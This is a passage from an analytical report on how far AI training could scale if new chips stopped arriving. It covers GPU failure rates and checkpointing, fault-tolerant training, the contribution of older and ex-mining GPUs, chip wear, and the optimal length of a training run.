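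Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this record into a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or one every three minutes for a cluster of a million GPUs. The failure rate depends on the number of physical chips, not on H100e. If Colossus 2 contained only Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, its 1.5 million H100e would be about 600,000 chips, with a failure every five minutes. A cluster of H100s with the same computing power would have failures more than twice as often.

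To limit the damage, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and of the state of its training, and return to the latest one after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work. If each checkpoint takes c seconds, the time between checkpoints is t, and failures occur at a rate of f per second, the share of time lost is

L = c/t + f × t/2.

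The first term is the time spent saving checkpoints. The second is the work repeated after failures, which on average come halfway between two checkpoints. The best interval is t = √(2c/f), at which L = √(2cf). For Llama 3, Epoch AI estimates that a checkpoint took 2.5 seconds, which gives an interval of about four minutes and a loss of 2.1% of the time. For the same model on a million GPUs, the best interval falls to 30 seconds and the time lost rises to 17%. Keeping checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs could cut the saving time to 0.32 seconds and the time lost to 6%.

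Replacing broken machines doesn't have to take long either. A million GPUs fill 125,000 servers, and Epoch AI calculates that 480 spare servers would be enough even if each repair took a day. Most interruptions don't destroy a chip, so a cutoff alone would not make it impossible to keep that many spares. Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs.

But the formula omits restart time, which Meta later found was the main problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, failures came every 18 minutes and each restart took up to 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful work. Restarts had become slower as well as more frequent. Reconnecting the chips alone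 took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

Interruptions may rise faster than the number of chips. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or one per 83,000 GPU-hours at eight GPUs per server. A failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs is one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The larger cluster may have been newer and still had early faults, or its extra networking may have caused some of the difference.

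Some faults corrupt a run's calculations without stopping it. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from such faults to only seven machines. The investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, a faulty machine had corrupted 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters. Machines pooled from many owners would need thorough testing before training began.

### Training through failures

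Meta divided the cluster into replicas that can fail separately. When a chip breaks, its replica goes offline and the rest continue. The repaired replica copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero for one step, after which all the replicas match again.

Meta tested this once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s spread over four buildings. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that each failure would stop the whole cluster for 3 minutes and leave it with 11 replicas for another 7. Useful time would then be

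(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

That figure appears to depend on two repairs that Meta had not yet retested at full scale. One was to the system that smooths sudden changes in power demand, and the other was to a software bug. Each problem had added 45 seconds to the stall. If each stall lasted nearly 5 minutes, as first measured, useful time would be about 72%. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, frequent failures made no clear difference to the quality of the final model.

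Even this method would not work with a million GPUs. At the failure rate Meta saw with 100,000, a million would have a failure every 1.8 minutes, and a 3-minute stall after each would leave almost no time for training. The replicas would have to train without waiting for each other, as they do in Decoupled DiLoCo. In the Google team's simulation of 2.4 million chips, one synchronised cluster did useful work 18% of the time if it had to stop for every failure and 40% if it could continue with fewer chips. Sixteen decoupled groups did useful work 86% of the time.

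The simulation in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* uses a pessimistic failure rate of one per chip per year, more than three times what Meta saw at 100,000 GPUs. Its recovery time is optimistic, since it assumes a group can reorganise itself in tens of seconds, while Meta's restarts took minutes. Smaller groups should restart faster, so the two recovery times are compatible, but nobody has published a test on a million real chips.

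| Training method | Chips | Useful time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's ByteRobust system | 9,600 | 97% | Three-month run |
| Llama 3, synchronised | 16,384 | Over 90% | Record of a 54-day period |
| Meta, synchronised | 32,000 | 95–97% | Recurring training job |
| Meta, synchronised | 100,000 | 44% | Calculated from failure and restart times |
| Meta, separate replicas | 98,000 | 80% | Calculated from one test |
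| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 groups | 2.4 million | 86% | Simulation |

The ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The rows cover different machines, models and failure rates, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) reports that no earlier study had compared such methods on the same cluster with the same failures.

The losses are modest when measured in years of growth. At the old rate of fivefold a year, a run with 80% useful time loses the equivalent of 0.14 years, and one with 44% loses half a year. The efficiencies assumed earlier for pools of linked sites already allow for interruptions, so the estimated gain from pooling already includes these losses.

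## How much would older chips and former mining cards add?

The estimates for pooled runs counted every H100e equally, whether it came from one new chip or several old ones. But old chips use more electricity for the same work, cause more interruptions and can slow the newer chips running alongside them. Accounting for these problems changes the estimates very little, because the AI industry has grown so fast that old chips supply only a small part of its computing power.

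### The stock by generation

Nvidia's A100 first shipped in June 2020. Its successors, the Hopper-generation H100 and H200, dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. The Blackwell generation, mainly the B200 and B300, overtook them in 2025. At peak, an A100 runs about a third as fast as an H100, and a Blackwell chip runs about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Chip family | Sold 2022–2025 (million H100e) | Share |
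|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.3 | 2% |
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.6 | 23% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 8.7 | 42% |
| Google TPU | 4.0 | 20% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1.1 | 5% |
| AMD Instinct | 1.0 | 5% |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.7 | 3% |

Most of these figures are sums of Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates of quarterly sales, but three rows include later evidence. The estimates for Nvidia and Google stop in autumn 2025. Spending figures from Epoch AI imply another 2.2 million H100e of Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e. The January estimates for Amazon included 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but according to Epoch AI, Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, so its row is now lower.

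Old chips have a small share because of the growth rate. If the stock multiplies by g each year, the chips more than n years old are whatever remains of the stock of n years ago, so their share is at most

1/g^n.

When the stock triples every year, chips over two years old make up at most a ninth of it, and chips over three years old at most a twenty-seventh. Sales figures are fairly close to this. Chipmakers sold about 7 million H100e before 2025, or 13% of the roughly 50 million they will have sold by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

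Epoch AI estimates that Ampere, the A100's generation, supplied 87% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips at the end of 2022, 62% at the end of 2023 and 21% at the end of 2024. Ampere's computing power hardly changed during 2024, while Hopper's grew more than sixfold. The Ampere chips total about 0.8 million H100e by this estimate, well above the table's figure, partly because the estimate includes chips sold before 2022. They are only 2% of the roughly 40 million H100e now running. The V100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the A100, supplies about 0.2%.

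If a pooled run already used every chip sold since the start of 2025 that is still in operation, or about 33 million H100e, adding the 7 million from earlier years would make it 21% larger. At the old growth rate of fivefold a year, that equals about six weeks of growth. The Ampere chips alone would add the equivalent of two to five days of growth.

Older chips matter more to some developers than to the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's model of OpenAI's compute implies about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, so Hopper supplied more than a third of the company's computing power. About half of Anthropic's power capacity probably served Trainium2 chips. To use everything it had for one training run, either company would have to combine very different machines.

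### Old and new chips compared

| Chip | First sold | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | IT power per H100e (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 40 or 80 | 1.6–2.0 | 2.9 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.5 | about 190 | 8 | 0.8 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | about 290 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Trainium2 | 2024 | 0.66 | 96 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
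| TPU v6e | 2024 | 0.93 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The A100 has a lot of memory for its computing speed. Three 80 GB A100s, which together are about as fast as one H100, have 240 GB of memory and almost twice the H100's memory bandwidth. But it takes eight A100s to match one Blackwell chip, so a cluster of A100s with the same computing power needs eight times as many connections and would have roughly eight times as many failures. NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips, is also slower on the A100, at 600 GB/s compared with 1,800 GB/s on a Blackwell chip.

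Older chips fall further behind when training uses smaller number formats. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. Most 8-bit training uses floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range than integers, but the A100 can do fast 8-bit arithmetic only with integers, so it has to do that work in 16 bits. In a run that uses 8-bit floating point, an A100 is therefore worth about 0.16 of an H100, half its value in the table. Hopper chips can do 8-bit training but lack Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic.

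Electricity would be a weaker reason to retire old chips after a cutoff than it is now. An A100 with its share of the server and network draws about 0.93 kW, so it uses about 8,100 kWh in a year of constant use. At 8 cents per kWh, that costs about $650 before cooling, compared with the $10,000 to $15,000 the chip originally cost. Owners now replace such chips because power is scarce and a newer chip does three times as much work with the same amount. If no newer chips were coming and data centres had power to spare, few owners would have a reason to switch an A100 off.

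How long developers normally use a chip for frontier training is therefore a poor guide to how long they could use it in a cutoff. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. By that pattern, developers would be moving their largest runs off the H100 about now. But they switch because a better chip is available, not because the old one has stopped working.

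### How one slow chip holds back a cluster

In ordinary synchronised training, every chip has to finish its part of a step before the next step can begin. If all chips get equal shares of the work, the fast ones finish early and wait. A cluster of N chips then runs at

N × speed of the slowest chip.

Adding one A100 to 1,000 H100s would cut the cluster's speed from 1,000 H100e to about 316. The table applies this rule to the Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to late 2025, except the slow H20 made for China.

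| Generations in the run | Chips (millions) | Speed with equal shares (million H100e) | Speed with shares matched to each chip (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Blackwell and Hopper | 7.0 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Blackwell, Hopper and A100 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 11.2 |

If every chip gets an equal share of the work, 4.4 million Hopper chips add less than a tenth to what the Blackwell chips could do alone, and adding the A100s makes the run slower than using Blackwells alone. Giving each chip work in proportion to its speed would, in principle, recover all of the lost performance.

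One way to train on chips of different speeds is to give the faster ones more of the model's layers. If an A100 is five times as fast as another chip in the same pipeline, it should hold about five times as many layers. But it then needs about five times as much memory, which it may not have. *ETH* (2026), a paper on training with mixed chips, argues for dividing the data unevenly instead. Each group of chips holds the whole model, and a faster group processes more of each batch. The group works through its share in small pieces, so a larger share takes more time but little extra memory. A frontier batch contains thousands of separate texts, so it is easy to match each group's share closely to its speed. When the groups combine their gradients, they have to weight each one by the amount of data used to compute it.

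Tests on small mixed clusters show that better software speeds up training a lot. On three kinds of mixed cluster, *Zorse* (2025) trained models of up to 33 billion parameters at 1.5 to 4 times the speed of earlier systems. It uses data parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between servers, and it moves parameters out of a GPU's memory when they are not in use. *HARP* (2025) was 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier system in tests on eight mixed clusters with three model sizes. In one setup with 12 GPUs, a method that required uniform groups could have used only six of them.

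These ratios measure improvement over other software for mixed clusters, not the share of the chips' combined speed that the new systems reach. Tests with a dozen GPUs are also weak evidence of how the systems would perform on a million. Part of HARP's evidence comes from simulating an older chip by slowing down A100s and limiting their memory.

A developer with several large sites can avoid most of the problem by using only one kind of chip at each site, since Decoupled DiLoCo already lets sites train at different speeds. Separating chips by site would also be the easiest way to combine Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, which use different software and networks. Even if all the chips sold before 2025 ran at half efficiency in a pooled run, the pool would lose only about 9% of its effective compute, or three weeks of growth.

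Owners could also use old chips for other work and move newer ones into training. The V100 dates from 2017 but can still serve small models. *High-Throughput LLM inference on Heterogeneous Clusters* (2025) combined eight V100s with one A800, a version of the A100 made for China, to run a 14-billion-parameter model. Better assignment of requests raised the chips' combined output by 33.6%.

This exchange may be a bad one for large models that work as agents. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) found that Blackwell systems could serve far more coding agents per megawatt than Hopper systems. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that newer chips have improved more at serving agents than at raw arithmetic. A company with both generations might do better to train on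 its Hoppers and serve agents on its Blackwells.

### How fast would a frozen stock wear out?

Estimates of a chip's lifetime vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three to six years as typical for Nvidia's chips. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years would be more realistic, and that the companies were overstating their profits.

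That dispute is mostly about how quickly chips lose economic value. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs lose about 30% of their price each year, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A cutoff would end competition from newer chips, so a chip would stay valuable for as long as it worked. The rate of permanent failure would then matter far more than the accounting lifetime.

Public evidence on permanent failures is thin. Epoch AI cites two records of GPU failures. In the first, a study of 18,688 GPUs in the American supercomputer Titan over six years found a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per GPU. The second is Meta's log from training Llama 3, whose 268 GPU-related failures work out at one per GPU every nine years. If failures arrive at a constant rate with an average of m years between them, the share of chips that fail at least once in a year is

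1 − e^(−1/m).

This gives 29% a year for Titan and 10.5% for Meta. Both are upper limits on permanent loss, because many of those GPUs worked again after a restart or repair. A permanent loss of 9% a year would mean that most of the failures in Meta's log had destroyed a chip, and 3% would mean a little over a quarter had. Meta's chips were also fairly new, and nobody has published a comparable record for large numbers of H100s in their fifth or sixth year.

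The table starts with 40 million H100e on the day of a cutoff and adds no chips after that. Its last row assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, figures Epoch AI used for a different purpose. The calculation accounts for the chips' current ages.

| Assumption | After 1 year (million H100e) | After 3 years | After 5 years | Growth lost by year 5, at g = 5 |
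|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% fail each year | 38.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 | 0.09 years |
| 9% fail each year | 36.4 | 30.1 | 25.0 | 0.3 years |
| Average life of five years | 38 | 28 | 10 | 0.9 years |

At 3% a year, the stock would be at 86% of its original size after five years (0.97^5 = 0.86) and would take 23 years to halve. At 9%, it would be at 62% after five years and would halve in a little over seven. In the last row, the stock shrinks slowly at first because most of the chips are new, then steeply as the many chips bought in 2025 and 2026 get old at about the same time.

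The last row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI based the five-year average lifetime on the records from Titan and Meta, which include temporary failures. Epoch AI needed the figure only to estimate how fast the stock had grown, and using three or nine years instead made almost no difference to that estimate. For a frozen stock, the average lifetime matters a great deal. A steep fall in the later years would be realistic if a part shared by all chips of one generation wore out at a similar age in each of them.

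Spare parts would determine how much of the surviving computing power stayed usable. Owners could still replace fans, power supplies and cables, although many of those also come from Taiwan. If a stack of HBM failed, they would have to replace the whole accelerator, because advanced packaging joins the memory permanently to the processor. Replacements could come only from stock bought before the cutoff or from other machines.

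Without such replacements, a small loss of chips would leave many servers incomplete. If 3% of chips failed each year, only 78% of eight-GPU servers would still have all their chips after one year (0.97^8), and 30% after five. Only 11% of 72-GPU Blackwell racks would be complete after one year. Owners would have to keep regrouping the working chips into full machines. This is fairly easy with H100 servers, because their eight GPUs are separate modules. In most Blackwell systems, however, two GPUs share a board with a processor. If one failure took both out of use, a 3% failure rate would remove 5.9% of the chips each year.

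Wear would lower the growth rate, which pooling would not affect. In the first few years, though, the reduction would be tiny compared with the growth that the cutoff had stopped.

### What happened to Ethereum's mining cards

Until September 2022, the main use of millions of graphics cards was mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Miners, who mostly used ordinary gaming cards, competed to solve otherwise useless calculations and earned new coins when they won. On 15 September, an upgrade known as the Merge ended mining by replacing this contest with a system in which holders of the currency put up their own coins as a deposit.

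Nobody counted the cards, but the network's speed gives an estimate. Just before the Merge, miners were making about 900 trillion attempts (hashes) per second. A typical card managed 30 to 100 million. At an average of 50 million, the network needed

9 × 10^14 / (5 × 10^7) = 18 million cards.

The plausible range is about 12 to 23 million, because the average speed is uncertain and purpose-built machines did some of the mining. Popular models included Nvidia's RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 and AMD's RX 580 and 5700 XT. Nvidia also sold CMP, a line of cards without video outputs, only for mining.

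These cards played almost no part in the large training runs that followed, although in theory they had a huge amount of computing power for AI. If the average card could do 20 to 40 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 18 million cards were equivalent to 360,000 to 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together came to about 860,000 H100e at the end of 2022.

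One reason was that many cards had only 6 to 12 GB of memory, because Ethereum mining needed only about 5 GB. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's records. An 8 GB card can therefore hold about half a billion parameters. One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 140 such cards, compared with at least 14 A100s with 80 GB each.

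Those 140 cards would also have to exchange data constantly, and mining machines had almost no capacity for that. A mining card works alone and sends back a result only when it finds a rare solution, so owners usually connected each card through the narrowest kind of slot, which carries at most about 1 GB/s in each direction. An A100's links carry 300 GB/s each way. The machines also had cheap processors, little ordinary memory and often a household internet connection. Owners could have moved the best cards into proper servers, but the cards would still have lacked fast links. The licence for Nvidia's gaming software also banned use in data centres for anything except cryptocurrency mining.

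Most of the cards went elsewhere. Some miners switched to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic, whose rewards were too small for so many new miners. Others sold their cards to gamers, and second-hand prices fell.

CoreWeave is the best-known miner that became an AI company, but it did so mainly with new chips. It began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto and was already renting out computing power before the Merge. In early 2022 the research group EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model trained on 96 A100s that CoreWeave supplied. After the Merge, CoreWeave bought H100s in large numbers. In August 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips, and by the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 GPUs. Its mining business contributed experience of running GPUs, contacts with suppliers, and investors willing to finance hardware.

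The Canadian miner Hive reused more of its cards. It owned about 38,000 Nvidia cards, many of them workstation or data-centre models with more memory than gaming cards, and rented some out for AI and other computing. Even if all 38,000 had been A40s, a data-centre card with about 15% of an H100's speed, they would have amounted to less than 6,000 H100e. To offer more serious AI capacity, Hive ordered several hundred H100s and H200s in late 2024.

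Hut 8, another Canadian miner, bought five conventional data centres in early 2022 and planned to use its mining GPUs there for AI and rendering. Its first large AI service, in 2024, ran on about 1,000 new H100s. At the end of 2025 it signed a 15-year lease, worth about $7 billion, to provide 245 MW of data-centre capacity in Louisiana for Anthropic's use. By then Hut 8 was mainly selling its ability to find power, build sites and raise money.

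Mining sites and their power contracts have been reused for AI. In 2024 CoreWeave leased about 200 MW from the bitcoin miner Core Scientific for 12 years. Core Scientific had to convert the sites and remove its bitcoin machines, which can do only one kind of calculation, before GPUs could be installed. CoreWeave needed the grid connections, because getting a new one can take years.

The Merge is an imperfect test of a cutoff, because AI developers could still buy new and much better chips. Nvidia sold about 420,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023, according to Epoch AI, which is more than the low estimate for all the mining cards. Few developers had a reason to spend months making old cards work. After a cutoff they would have that reason, and training methods have improved since then. Agora's run, for example, used mostly consumer GPUs. Data-centre chips such as the A100 also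 have the memory and links that mining cards lacked, so the failure of the mining cards is weak evidence about how useful older data-centre chips would be.

But the potential gain from former mining cards has almost disappeared. If all 18 million still worked and ran at full efficiency, they would add 1% to 2% to the computing power of the chips now running, equal to two to four days of growth. Former miners have had more success supplying buildings and power for newly made chips, but that would not help either, because a cutoff would leave hardly any new chips.

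## How long could one training run last if better chips stopped arriving?

A developer can enlarge a run by training for longer on the same chips. All the ceilings so far are for 100-day runs, which is close to current practice. If no better chips were coming, developers would have less reason to stop so soon. But software would probably still be improving, and a developer that starts a very long run commits to methods that may be outdated by the end.

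### Why a later start can win

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper, shows that someone with a large enough calculation can finish sooner by waiting and buying a faster computer. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, this is true of any calculation that would take more than about 26 months on today's machines.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same reasoning to AI. Suppose a developer must finish a model by date T, has a fixed budget, and buys all its chips on the day training starts, S. Hardware improves at a continuous rate g, so a dollar buys computing speed in proportion to e^(gS). (A quantity that grows by a factor r each year has g = ln r.) The chips run until the deadline, so the compute per dollar is

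F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S),

where H₀ is the speed a dollar buys at the outset. Starting slightly later makes the chips faster at the rate g, but shortens a run of length L at the rate 1/L. Waiting pays as long as g is greater than 1/L. The two effects balance at

L = 1/g.

Even without a fixed deadline, a developer that wants to reach a given amount of compute as early as possible should wait to start until the run would take 1/g years.

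Better software has the same effect if the developer has to choose its training recipe on the first day. The two rates then add up:

L = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software).

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put the doubling time of hardware performance per dollar at 2.46 years, which on its own gives a limit of 3.6 years. For software they used research on image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Including it cut the limit to 1.2 years. Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025, with hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold:

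L = 1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress could be anywhere from two- to sixfold a year.

Growing budgets are another reason to wait, since a developer that starts later can afford more chips. With all three trends included, the 2022 figures give a limit of 6.5 months. But a developer that can add chips during a run can benefit from a growing budget without delaying the start. Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for that case in May 2026, which gives a limit of 10.2 months. After a cutoff there would be hardly any new chips to add, so the limit would again follow from the simple formula.

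### The limit after a cutoff

| Hardware progress | Algorithmic progress | Combined rate g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35× a year | 3× a year | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| None | 3× a year | 1.10 | 10.9 months |
| None | 1.5× a year | 0.41 | 30 months |
| 1.35× a year | None | 0.30 | 40 months |
| None | None | 0 | No limit |

A cutoff would remove hardware improvement from the calculation, but this would lengthen the best training run by only a little over two months, because hardware supplied just a fifth of the combined rate and software supplied most of it. If algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because researchers need growing amounts of compute to make and use new discoveries, the best length would rise to about two and a half years.

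The rate of software progress is also the least certain number in the calculation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from different evidence, the falling cost of running open models. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At tenfold, the best length for a training run after a cutoff would be 5.2 months. Across the interval, it would range from 3 to 17 months.

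Single advances can also be much larger than the yearly average. In September 2026, the start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its recipe matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. A developer that had just begun a two-year run with the older recipe would do better to start again with the new one. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, and the leading companies may already have had methods as good as Magic's.

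Making a run a few months longer or shorter than the best length only slightly reduces its effective compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software and, here, from better hardware too. The next table shows it for runs that all finish on the same day, as a share of the maximum.

| Run length | Before a cutoff | Cutoff, algorithms 3× a year | Cutoff, algorithms 1.5× a year |
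|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 57% | 25% |
| 6 months | 94% | 86% | 45% |
| 12 months | 94% | over 99% | 73% |
| 24 months | 46% | 66% | 98% |
| 36 months | 17% | 33% | 98% |

Before a cutoff, a training run of 6 to 12 months achieves nearly as much as one of the optimal length, and a three-month run achieves two thirds as much. If chips stopped improving and software progress slowed, a three-month run would achieve less than half of what the same chips could achieve in a longer run.

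### How long runs have lasted

Real runs have been shorter than the model's limit. In Epoch AI's records, GPT-3 took about 15 days in 2020, Google's PaLM 64 days in 2022 and GPT-4 95 days in 2023. A few developers with fewer chips trained for longer, such as the research institute in Abu Dhabi that trained Falcon-180B for 180 days.

Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models (those in the top five by training compute at release) has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2018, found annual growth of 1.53-fold in training time, 1.69-fold in the number of chips and 1.41-fold in the speed of each chip. Longer runs have therefore contributed about a third of the growth in training compute.

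Training runs seem to have lengthened mostly before GPT-4. Gemini 1.0 Ultra trained for 100 days, Llama 3.1 405B for 89 and Grok 3 for 90. If run length had kept growing 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. The 2027 date therefore looks early, although developers have published few run lengths since. One recent run, the pretraining of MAI-Base-1 on about 8,000 GPUs, was much shorter. Microsoft AI (2026) lost 51 hours, a tenth of the total time, to interruptions and other overhead, which implies that the run took three weeks.

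### Do developers behave as the model assumes?

In 2023, Harvard students working with Epoch AI researchers tested the model against past training runs. Their LessWrong post, *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, began with 746 runs, but only 95 had enough information for most of the tests.

The post disputes two assumptions made by Sevilla and colleagues. They treat hardware progress as smooth, but a new generation of chips appears only every one to two years, so a developer that delays by a few months usually gets the same chips. They also count the full price of the chips against a single run, but the owner can reuse them or rent them out, which makes it much cheaper to buy a large number for a short run. If developers could rent unlimited chips for any length of time, their best choice under the model would be to wait until just before the deadline and rent an enormous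 number.

The data also fit the model badly. The average run used a GPU that was 2.5 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. If developers were trading run length against hardware quality, the longer runs within any one year should have used less cost-effective chips. The students found this pattern only in 2016, for which they had four data points. People from EleutherAI told them that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs around them.

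Another of their tests is weaker. The students found that longer runs delivered far more compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. But they calculated compute per dollar by multiplying speed per dollar by run length, so a strong correlation with length was almost inevitable.

The students were more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers have chosen run lengths, but they did not refute the limit itself. The longest run in their data lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeds only the strictest version of the limit, which they put at 5.4 months. They roughly estimated from the data that runs would stay below about six months until 2030.

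In a later reply under the post, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about a year, at least while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also treats one year as a soft limit, but says runs could last longer if developers expected slower progress.

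A cutoff would create those conditions. The students' first objection, about whether hardware improves smoothly or in jumps, would no longer matter if hardware stopped improving. Their point about reusing chips would become more important, because a scarce chip can't serve users, run experiments or train something else while it is being used for one run, and the formula leaves out this loss.

### What else the model leaves out

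Competition favours short runs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2026 that a six-week delay in pretraining is "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competitive pressure probably explains the usual 90 days better than the formula does. It would continue after a cutoff, since rivals could still release models with better software. A government project or a merged effort would face less of it.

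Other omissions favour longer runs. The formula leaves out a developer's ability to change its recipe partway through a run, as OpenAI did in 2018 and 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at a team video game. The run lasted ten months, including 180 days of training once restarts and discarded work are excluded. In that time the team changed the model or its training environment more than twenty times, about once every two weeks. It used a procedure it called surgery, which converts the old network into one with a different size or different inputs but the same behaviour, so that training can resume with little loss. Some attempts at surgery failed, and the network had only 159 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

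How much this helps depends on which improvements a developer can adopt halfway. A better architecture is difficult to retrofit, but a developer can switch to better training data at almost any time, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most software progress. Suppose a developer can adopt a share φ of each year's software progress during the run and has to forgo the rest. With no hardware progress, the best length becomes

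L = −ln(1 − φ) / (φ × g_software).

With algorithms improving threefold a year, the limit on a training run's length rises from 10.9 months to 15 if the run can adopt half of that progress, and to 22 if it can adopt four fifths. The limit disappears as the adoptable share, φ, approaches 1.

A developer can also keep training a model it has already released. The compute spent on the earlier version is not lost, and the developer can release updated versions during the run, which removes much of the commercial cost of a long run. The main drawback is that the model stays the same size unless the developer enlarges it with a technique such as "surgery". Training a model of fixed size on more and more text improves it less than increasing the model size and the data together.

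A shortage of data could limit a run's length before time does. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run on all of Colossus 2 would need about 120 trillion tokens if it lasted 100 days, about 230 trillion if it lasted a year, and about 370 trillion if it lasted 30 months. By comparison, Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion. Developers can repeat good text, generate synthetic text or do more reinforcement learning, and these would probably make up most of a very long run.

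### The duration multiplier

A training run's compute grows in proportion to its length, whereas adding distant chips loses some compute to slow links. A longer run also eases the synchronisation limit described earlier. The table compares a run of the best length after a cutoff with a 100-day run.

| Algorithmic progress | Best length | Duration multiplier | Years of trend at g = 5 | Gain in effective compute over a 100-day run ending on the same day |
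|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 5.2 months | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 3× a year | 10.9 months | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 2× a year | 17 months | 5.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.5× a year | 30 months | 9.0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

The last column is smaller than the multiplier because the longer run uses older algorithms. With algorithms improving threefold a year, an 11-month run does 3.3 times as much computing as a 100-day run, but it starts almost eight months earlier and misses the improvements made in between. The developer ties up its chips for those extra months for a gain equivalent to only 1.7 times the compute. Many developers would decide that the chips were worth more in other uses. The longer run would be more attractive if the developer could adopt improvements partway through.

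Permanent chip failures would slightly reduce the largest multiplier. At the failure rates of 3% to 9% a year considered earlier, a 30-month run would lose 4% to 11% of its compute.

A reasonable range for the duration multiplier is therefore 2 to 9, equivalent to 0.4 to 1.4 years of growth at the old rate of fivefold a year. The low end requires a run of a little over six months, which developers have already done. The high end requires about two and a half years, which makes sense only if software progress slows sharply or developers can adopt most of it during the run. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the most likely multiplier is about 3.

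## How would serving users compete with training for a fixed stock?

A developer that put all its chips into one 11-month training run would have none left to serve customers during that time. The estimates for pooling and for longer runs left this out because they assumed every chip was available for training. At present, the largest run accounts for a small part of a developer's chip use. It could therefore grow a lot, but any chips added to it would have to come from other uses.

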